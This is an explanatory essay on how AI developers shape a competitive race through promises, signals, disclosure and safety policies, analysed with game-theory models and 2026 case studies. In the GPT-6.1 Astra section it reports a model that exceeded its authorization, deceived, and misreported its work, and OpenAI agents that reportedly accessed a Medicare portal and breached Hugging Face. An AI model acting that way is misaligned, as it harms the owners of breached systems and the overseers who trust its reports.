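# How AI developers influence a race by means other than speed

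## What can a developer do to change a race besides building faster or slower?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable yet, or close to them. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each gains by being ahead of the others, and their competition is a race where haste also raises the risk of harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to the first company to develop a technology. The paper adds that AI may have no finish line, in which case companies race to stay ahead.

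Haste is dangerous because developing AI carefully takes time. A careful developer tests its systems for safety and security, studies their likely social effects before release, and sometimes delays or abandons a project. All of this takes staff and money that could have gone into capability. If one company cuts this work, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, which gives them a reason to cut as well. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman formally modeled this race to the bottom in 2016. The pressure to cut depends on an advantage to moving first, which Askell and colleagues concede may be weak or absent, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and act with a clearer view of the market and its regulation.

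A non-racing action is a choice a developer makes, other than how fast or carefully it builds, that changes what rivals believe, gain or are allowed to do. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing" the frontier, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Such a statement doesn't slow any training run by itself, but it may change the plans of rivals that believe it.

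Some decisions about building and releasing models also give outsiders information. When a developer holds back a finished model, the delay is a choice of speed and announcing it is a signal. A company can also delay without saying so, or present a delay caused by engineering trouble as caution. Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, is a product decision because it attracts users, and a disclosure because rivals can inspect the model and build on it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that outsiders may draw conclusions from anything a company visibly does or omits, even if it didn't mean to signal anything.

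### Two games

The simplest account of why such actions might matter comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Suppose two developers each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or to race. Each receives 3 if both are careful and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 5 and its careful rival receives 0.

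| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 5 |
| **A races** | A: 5, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy, and by symmetry it is B's. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would have gotten 3 by being careful. Mutual racing is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

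If customers leave a company that cut corners when a careful rival offers an alternative, racing alone might bring 2 instead of 5, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Stag hunt | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 2 |
| **A races** | A: 2, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

A now does better by matching B, being careful if B is careful (3 rather than 2) and racing if B races (1 rather than 0), so mutual care and mutual racing are both equilibria. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Some writers on AI call the same structure a trust dilemma or, more loosely, a coordination game.

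The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's being careful. Care is then worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should be careful whenever *p* is above one half. Good evidence that B will be careful is therefore enough, without rewarding or punishing A. In the prisoner's dilemma, such evidence doesn't help, because care is still worth 3*p* but racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), which is larger for every *p*. If anything, a developer certain of its rival's restraint has more to gain by exploiting it. To prevent this, someone must change the payoffs or the rules, or the developers must meet repeatedly so that each can respond to what the other does. Askell and colleagues note that the stag hunt is the easier problem because whatever solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but not the reverse.

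### Which game describes AI?

Much of the debate about this concerns states, but the same structure applies to companies. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the policy research organisation RAND, gives the clearest account of what separates the two games. It models two countries pursuing AI that can substitute for human thought on most important tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of coming first falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

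A country that accelerates against a baseline rival raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is less than *c*, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual acceleration. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25 (invented numbers), the gain is 2 and mutual restraint gives each country 6. Accelerating alone gives 7 when *c* is 1, so restraint is not an equilibrium, but it gives 5 when *c* is 3, so restraint can hold. Despite its title, then, the report describes two games, and which one applies depends on the size of the danger relative to the prize.

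In this model, a country still does best to accelerate if its rival does, however large *c* is, because the rival's acceleration already imposes the full cost on both. This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country is as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations.

Several writers hold that the danger is large enough to rule out the prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that this danger makes a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, a trust dilemma instead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and dispute its premises. They argue that racing adds several independent risks of catastrophe and that winning may not bring the domination that advocates of racing expect. They accept that racing may make sense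 against an opponent certain to race, but they deny that opponents are certain to race and point out that each side's conduct affects what its opponents do.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how harmful losing control of AI must be for two states to pause rather than race. Based on surveys of researchers, they assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. Evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty both race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, the states are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9, each prefers to pause even if the other races. If one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other, seeing a last chance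 to overtake, races on.

The fact that AI companies are racing does not show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. In its analogy, several cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The other cities' haste is no evidence of what is inside. This argument is weaker as advice to a single company, because in a stag hunt a rival's haste is a reason to race, even if the rival is foolish to do so. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, still starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China.

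Fudenberg and Koh's model is the most direct one for companies. Two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The result depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the model's actual risk, which may rise over time. In one worked example, the firms race if the effective hazard is below 0.5. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and both firms racing is not. In between, either can happen. At 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This small difference is enough to keep a firm racing if it expects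 its rival not to slow down.

When the hazard is low, each of Fudenberg and Koh's firms earns more if both race than if both pace, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same ordering, since in each round two unsafe players receive 2 each and two safe players receive 1 each. Mutual safety yields the higher expected total only if the risk that a player accumulates through unsafe play can exceed about 13 per cent. Developers in a Deadlock have no shared interest in slowing down, so promises or inspections would not benefit them, and any case for restraint would have to rest on harm to other people.

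That harm is the main reason for caution in applying the argument about states to companies. In all these games, only the loss a player expects to bear itself counts. Askell and colleagues observe that a company has too little incentive to prevent harm to people who are not its customers, unless liability or regulation makes it pay. A danger large enough to put a government in a stag hunt may therefore leave a company in a prisoner's dilemma or a Deadlock. Companies also differ in how large they think the danger is. If one developer thinks the risk is small and races whatever the others do, a second that would have been careful if the first were has reason to race too. None of these models uses a measured value for the harm a disaster would cause, so they show what the answer depends on but not which game frontier developers are playing.

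### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make a developer more likely to be careful when others may or may not be, rather than relying on a single game. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language summary, describes cooperation as taking proper precautions while still competing.

The first condition, trust, is the probability *p* that a developer assigns to its rivals being careful. The other four concern the payoffs, and the stag hunt above shows how each lowers the trust a developer needs. With the original payoffs, the developer needs *p* above one half. Raising the shared gain from mutual care from 3 to 4 lowers that threshold to one third, as does reducing the gain from defecting (racing against a careful rival) from 2 to 1. OpenAI illustrates a low gain from defecting with a maker of USB connectors,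 who would get nothing from departing from the standard because the product would then fit few devices.

Low exposure means that a careful developer loses little when a rival defects. If the careful developer then receives 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold again falls to one third. European rules on lead-free solder had this effect because a manufacturer that kept using lead could not sell in that market and so posed little threat to those who complied. The last condition is a large shared loss when everyone is careless. Cutting the payoff of mutual racing from 1 to 0.5 also lowers the threshold to one third. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear companies founded and funded a body to inspect one another's plants.

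Fewer of these changes work in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual care becomes stable only if its payoff rises above 5 or the payoff of racing alone falls below 3. Protecting a developer that is careful while its rival races, or making mutual racing worse, is not enough. If these changes go so far that a developer would rather be careful alone than race against a racing rival, each developer wants to do the opposite of the other. Askell and colleagues warn that more trust weakens the reason to be careful in such a game, because a developer gains the most by racing when it expects its rival to be careful.

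The conditions also affect one another. When two leaders are nearly tied, each gains more from hurrying a little, and because each knows this about the other, they trust each other less. Changes in trust can also reinforce themselves, because a company that visibly trusts its rival more or less gives the rival reason to do the same.

Developers can work on these conditions through five kinds of non-racing action.

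| Action | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Statements and promises | Calling for a slower pace, or promising restraint if rivals do the same | Beliefs about intentions; also payoffs, if breaking the promise is costly |
| Disclosure | Publishing a model's test results or weights | Beliefs about capability and danger; also payoffs, if rivals can use what they learn |
| Monitoring | Admitting an outside assessor who follows unreleased models | Observability: how soon rivals learn of a change in conduct |
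| Rewards and sanctions | Sharing research with careful developers, or refusing to work with careless ones | Payoffs of care and of racing |
| Lobbying | Asking a government to require safety tests | Rules, and through them every developer's payoffs |

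## When do a developer's public statements change what rivals do?

Cheap talk is a statement that binds no one and has no direct consequences for the speaker. A press release about a company's commitment to safety is usually cheap talk, and so is a chief executive's remark that the industry should slow down, unless the company would suffer for not meaning it. A rival can judge such a statement by asking whether a developer with the opposite intention would have made it too. If so, the statement gives the rival no reason to change its beliefs.

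In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer benefits if its rival is careful, whether it plans to be careful itself or to race. It will therefore promise to be careful either way, so the rival can't tell from the promise what the developer plans to do. Even if the rival believed the promise, it would still race, because racing is its dominant strategy.

Talk is more likely to change what a rival does in the stag hunt, where both sides want to coordinate. If B believes A's promise to be careful, B will be careful too, and A then has no reason to break its word. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out a weakness in this reasoning in 1990. If A has privately decided to race because it doubts B, it gets 2 if B is careful and 1 if B races, so it has a reason to promise to be careful anyway. Talk is fully reliable only when the speaker gains nothing by misleading the listener, as when two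 companies need the same technical format and don't mind which.

People seem to trust such promises more than Aumann's argument would suggest. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), pairs of people played a stag hunt for money. Almost no pairs reached the better outcome without messages, about half did when one player could announce a plan, and about nine in ten did when both could. These players risked only small sums, whereas a developer that misjudges its rival may lose its lead, so the experiment is only weak evidence about AI companies.

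### How a statement gets its meaning

Rosenstock uses a simple model to explain why some statements become informative. A sender sees how a coin landed and picks one of two messages. A receiver, who can't see the coin, uses the message to guess heads or tails, and both earn the same reward if the guess is right. Neither message means anything at first, but the players repeat successful choices and try others after a failure until they settle on a meaning for each message. This can happen without any reasoning. If those who communicate well survive more often, or if others copy them, the whole population ends up with one language. If one message is harder to send, the players will tend to keep it for the less likely outcome.

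An AI company may know things that nobody else does, such as whether it would really delay a dangerous model. A phrase like "responsible development" conveys such information only if the companies that use it behave differently from those that don't. Rosenstock therefore holds that declarations of ethical commitment cannot signal ethical intent on their own.

The assumption of a shared reward carries over least well, because a company that cuts corners may profit when others misread it. Rosenstock discusses this problem as "fakeability", the ease of sending a signal without doing what it stands for. Companies that know which signals earn trust have a reason to fake them. But signals that are hard to fake may cost too much for a company to survive in a competitive market.

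### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that rivals believe because a developer with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. Suppose a developer signals by long delaying the release of a model, and a rival's restraint in response is worth 4 to the developer. A careful developer loses 3 from the delay, because it would have spent part of the time on testing anyway. An opportunist, a developer that means to race while its rival holds back, loses 6, because it gives up its whole head start. The careful developer has a net gain of 1 from delaying and the opportunist would have a net loss of 2, so only the careful one delays. The rival can then safely respond with restraint.

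| Case (invented numbers) | Careful developer | Opportunist | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal costs the opportunist 6 | 4 − 3 = 1, sends | 4 − 6 = −2, does not send | Which kind of developer it faces |
| Signal costs the opportunist 3.5 | 4 − 3 = 1, sends | 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, sends | Nothing |
| Signal costs the opportunist 6, but the rival's restraint is worth 8 to it | 4 − 3 = 1, sends | 8 − 6 = 2, sends | Nothing |

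The signal fails once the opportunist's cost of sending it falls below 4, because the opportunist then profits from sending it too. Suppose the rival initially gives the sender a 40 per cent chance of being careful and, as in the stag hunt above, needs that chance to be 50 per cent to hold back. If both kinds of developer send the signal, the rival's estimate stays at 40 per cent and it races.

A signal can partly work even if opportunists sometimes send it. If an opportunist with a cost of 3.5 sends it two times in three, seeing the signal raises the rival's estimate of the chance that the developer is careful to 50 per cent. The rival is then indifferent between racing and holding back. If it holds back seven times in eight, the opportunist's expected gain from signalling equals its cost of 3.5. The careful developer still comes out ahead by 0.5, but its rival races one time in eight even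 after seeing the signal.

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of cost in 1997. A sunk cost, like the delay in the example, is one that the sender incurs when it sends the signal and can't recover whatever it does next. A sender can also "tie its hands" by arranging to incur a cost only if it breaks its promise. Suppose an opportunist would gain 4 by breaking a promise but incur a penalty of 5. It may make the promise as readily as a careful developer, but it will then keep it. The rival doesn't learn which kind of developer it faces, but it doesn't need to, because the penalty gives even an opportunist a reason to keep the promise.

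A developer can tie its hands by making a public commitment that carries a penalty if broken. This is little burden to an honest developer, which never incurs the penalty. However, the penalty deters an opportunist only if someone is likely to notice a breach. Suppose the opportunist would gain 4 by breaking its word and the penalty is 5. If the chance of discovery is 70 per cent, the expected penalty is 3.5, so the opportunist breaks its word. The chance must be above 80 per cent to deter it.

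In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply these ideas to states. They suppose that the United States may develop AI that gives it overwhelming power over other countries, and that an adversary may attack first because it fears for its survival. The United States has a hidden "type", meaning how much it would want to use such power against others. The United States sends signals of restraint, and the adversary decides whether it feels safe enough not to attack.

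Sunk costs work poorly here because the prize is so large that an aggressive state might accept almost any loss to look peaceful, wait until it has the power and then use it. The last row of the table shows the same failure on a small scale. Tied hands are more promising, but the penalty for breaking a promise must exceed what even a very aggressive United States would expect to gain by breaking it, and damage to its reputation is unlikely to be that large. Patell and Guest add that voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Other states usually enforce promises through later dealings, but this works only if they are still able to do so.

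Patell and Guest describe two general difficulties in making restraint credible. The first, "power shift", is that a signal sent today is weak evidence of how a state will act once it is far stronger. The second, "type shift", is that intentions change, because new people take office or because power changes the people who hold it. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is hard to achieve if the adversary is certain that the United States alone will get these capabilities. They find it easier under realistic uncertainty, since the adversary may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would misuse it. A modest signal may then be enough to prevent an attack. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared act very difficult or impossible rather than merely less worthwhile.

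Both difficulties apply to companies. A developer that automated its own research might get so far ahead that no penalty from its rivals would matter. A new chief executive or new investors could also abandon a promise their predecessors made sincerely. Companies have an easier task in other ways. They can sign contracts that courts enforce, and a leading company still depends on customers, staff and regulators who can punish it. A fearful rival is also likely to speed up rather than attack. The point about uncertainty applies to companies too. In the stag hunt, a developer that thinks its rival has a 45 per cent chance of being careful needs only slightly better evidence to hold back.

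### Statements about progress

Developers also make claims about their progress when they announce products early, forecast when AI will reach some level, or boast about what their models can do. Such claims usually prove right or wrong in time, unlike most statements about intentions. The motives for misleading also differ. A developer may exaggerate its progress to discourage competitors, or play it down to avoid provoking them.

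Other industries offer some evidence about early announcements. In 1964 IBM announced a very fast computer, later the System/360 Model 91, to compete with a machine from Control Data. Orders for Control Data's machine fell, though IBM did not deliver its own until 1967. Control Data sued, and IBM settled in 1973. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed in a model that an early announcement can help a new technology succeed when it would otherwise have failed, because some customers wait for it instead of adopting the old one. *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) studied software announcements and found patterns consistent with some firms deliberately announcing products too early in order to keep competitors out.

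Early announcements reduce sales of a company's current product, because some customers wait for the next one. The risk of losing sales limits bluffing, but honest companies face it too. The evidence mostly concerns customers and possible entrants. There is less evidence about close rivals already committed to the race, which may respond to an impressive announcement by working faster.

A forecast can give rivals reasons both to slow down and to speed up. The employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A rival that accepts this learns that both the danger and the prize are near. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, such news raises both the downside of accelerating and the value of winning, so it makes mutual restraint possible only if the downside rises enough.

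### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three acts from 2026 show how hard it is to infer a developer's intentions from its conduct. On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorization and in how it told users about its work (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The *Journal* also reported that the model was more deceptive than the previous version.

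OpenAI may have withheld the new model to follow its own standard, even though this meant giving up income shortly before its developer conference. It may also have acted out of self-interest, because the model was a bad product. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so a developer with no concern for the wider public might have withheld it too. OpenAI's agents had already gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June and breached the AI company Hugging Face in July, and another incident could have been expensive.

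OpenAI also had other new models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that two more GPT-6 models followed the week before the cancellation. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI therefore gave up something by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, but an opportunist would probably not have given up much more by doing the same. Under the test in the worked example, the cancellation is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions.

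Rivals could see that OpenAI was not releasing the model, but they could not see the test results or tell whether development had slowed. A company can keep using a model internally after deciding not to sell it. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI had also suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools. That would set OpenAI back more in a race than withholding a release, but it is harder for outsiders to check. A newspaper reported the decision first, which suggests that OpenAI did not plan it as a message to rivals, although companies sometimes leak on purpose.

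An earlier slowdown at OpenAI didn't lead its main rival, Anthropic, to slow down too. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra because of cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model for that reason. Anthropic insisted the same month that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

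### The postponed share offering

On September 11, Sam Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He called it "an ill-advised moment" to do so, given the work needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He argued that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that don't obviously serve its business or its shareholders. If he meant it, staying private could make later restraint easier, because fewer investors could object.

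OpenAI had financial reasons to delay going public before Altman gave this one. In June, the *New York Times* reported that the company was leaning toward 2027, partly because SpaceX's shares had fallen after an initial jump when it went public. That month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) described Altman as holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if growth stayed fast. She said that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). OpenAI had never published a target date (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*), so Altman had no public promise to withdraw.

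A company gives up almost nothing by doing what it would probably have done anyway, so rivals learn little about its motives from the act. Altman may have been sincere about safety, but a rival could not infer that from OpenAI's IPO delay. The delay also has little bearing on the race, because a company can postpone its share offering and keep training models at full speed. OpenAI kept seeking private money, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reports that it cut its target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had expected.

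Anthropic did not follow. Three days after Altman's interview, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) reported that the company was still likely to go public in 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO as it competes for AI dominance* also describes it going ahead despite growing concern about safety.

### The employee statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, an employee statement published in July 2026, has 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies. They include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they do not ask any company to slow down now.

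Signing carried little risk because the request binds no employer and each signatory joined more than a thousand others. An executive who intended to race could have signed as easily as one who did not. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason that doesn't depend on signing being risky, which is that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate.

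A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in a stag hunt because each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to expect. Suppose the research chiefs of two companies, A and B, both privately want a way to slow down. If neither knows the other's view, both companies may race. If A learns B's view but B doesn't know this, B may still expect A to race, and so race itself. A has to allow for that. A public list of names removes this kind of doubt.

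The statement made it common knowledge that many insiders want the option of slowing down. It also said that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a comment that no single actor is willing to stop unilaterally. A developer that reads this has more reason to help design a joint arrangement, as Schulman urged, but no more reason to expect its rivals to be careful before one exists.

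People who ask the government for a slowdown may be worried by what they see up close and want others to know, or they may want their companies to look responsible while carrying on as before. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* lists what leading companies could gain from a slowdown itself: it might delay stricter laws, hold back smaller competitors, give the companies time to recover their spending and provide an excuse if progress stalls. These motives fit executives better than the many signatories who have no part in company strategy. When the heads of the largest developers endorsed pacing in September, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know it was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's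 most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

The July statement may have made those September endorsements easier, since each executive had seen senior people at rival companies sign it. But the endorsements also came days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned over safety, and Estrada describes the calls to slow down as following Coxon's post. The order of events therefore doesn't show how much of the effect came from the statement and how much from the resignation.

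## Do promises to hold back survive competition?

A developer that won't slow down alone can still promise to hold back if, or as long as, its rivals do the same. Unlike a unilateral promise, which holds whatever rivals do, this is a conditional commitment. In one version, "we will if they will", the developer races until its rivals are careful. In another, the promise has an escape clause, so the developer is careful from the start but may race once a rival does.

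These promises give a rival quite different incentives. Suppose that every quarter two developers, A and B, earn the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above. A keeps its word but takes some time to learn what B is doing.

| A's promise | What B earns per quarter if careful | What B earns per quarter if it races |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | 3 | 5 |
| With an escape clause | 3 | 5 until A finds out, then 1 |
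| "We will if they will" | 0 until A finds out, then 3 | 1 |

B exploits A's unilateral promise, though it would not in the stag hunt, where B gets less from racing alone than from mutual care. The escape clause can deter B if A finds out soon enough that B is racing. Over eight quarters, B gets a payoff of 24 by being careful. If A needs two quarters to notice, B gets only 16 by racing. If A needs four, B gets 24 either way, and the clause no longer deters it. A finish line that B can see coming also weakens the clause, because B can be careful until A has no time left to respond, and then race.

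If A promises "we will if they will", B has to go first and accept lower earnings until A follows. If A follows after two quarters, B earns 18 over eight quarters, compared with 8 if both keep racing. If A never follows and B stays careful, B earns nothing. Going first is therefore worthwhile only if B thinks A is at least 44 per cent likely to keep its word. If A would take four quarters to follow, that threshold rises to two-thirds.

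If two developers each promise to hold back only once the other has proved itself careful, both can race forever without breaking their word, because neither condition is ever met. The problem gets worse with more rivals. If a developer waits for four competitors, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of proving itself careful, there is only a 41 per cent chance that all four will. Companies can avoid this by agreeing on a common starting date, or by signing a pledge that takes effect once everyone on a list has signed. One company can also start with a step small enough to take even if no rival follows.

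### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

OpenAI put a conditional commitment in its charter in 2018. In April 2025 it added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe harm. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has changed more often. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace the policy's clauses back to the first version in 2023. The later wording comes from versions 2.2 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) of the policy.

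| Text | Condition | What the company promised or reserved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building general AI first | "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project" |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | "we may adjust our requirements" |
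| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe | It might loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Anthropic's policy, from February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close competitors have strong safety measures | It will delay development and deployment "as needed" |

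The clause in OpenAI's charter rewards a rival for being ahead and careful, because that rival would gain a helper and lose a competitor. But OpenAI decides which projects count as value-aligned. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the rest to case-by-case agreements. Two developers could both adopt this clause and never act on it if each thought itself the safer one. OpenAI still cited the clause in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. In April 2026 it published new principles that leave out the promise to step aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

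OpenAI's 2025 clause sets conditions for lowering a safeguard. The company must first confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk, and judge that its own adjustment won't meaningfully increase the danger. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions slow a race to the bottom but don't prevent one, because if several companies promise only to stay a little safer than the least careful developer, that developer sets the level for all of them.

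Anthropic's original clause covered something close to a world emergency. From October 2024, Anthropic could use it if a competitor was ahead and less careful, which is ordinary in a race. Anthropic promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. It justified the clause by arguing that its own models would add little to the danger in that situation. Every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, their small additions may add up to a large one.

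### The 2026 revision

Until February 2026, Anthropic called its policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under the policy, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would "pause training" until it met that standard.

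Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, replaced this escape clause with a "we will if they will" promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them, and now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

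The promises to delay are also hard to trigger. They concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither condition holds when companies are closely matched and one of them is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also commits to a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, but not to delay for it.

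Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Whether this is right depends on how much a pause would change the others' conduct. Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 7.8 per cent, and it falls to 5.9 per cent if one stops and the others carry on as before. The pause would increase the total risk only if it raised each remaining developer's risk above about 2.7 per cent, for instance because they lost the fourth company's research or example. Anthropic gives no estimate of this effect.

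Anthropic also had practical reasons to change its policy. Anthropic (2026) reports that its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge while slower laboratory studies were inconclusive. The strongest safeguards might also have been impossible for one company. RAND had judged that its highest security level, which would protect a model from the most capable states, was not yet achievable. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

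Williams and Freund first disliked Anthropic's revision of its policy but came to view it more favourably. They think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a published report admitting to unacceptable risk won't cause the same alarm. But they also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They welcome the regular reports Anthropic now publishes on the overall risk of its models, although the company still largely assesses itself.

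Anthropic made this change by rewriting the policy, not by invoking its escape clause. Its board could approve the rewrite after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in the company's governance. A rival therefore has to treat a voluntary policy as lasting only as long as the company wants to keep it. In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Rivals can't rely on that, because it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

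### Have developers kept earlier promises?

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero there.

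A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company may guard its weights well without publishing how, so the scores measure visible compliance better than actual compliance. But competitors have much the same evidence when deciding whether to trust a promise.

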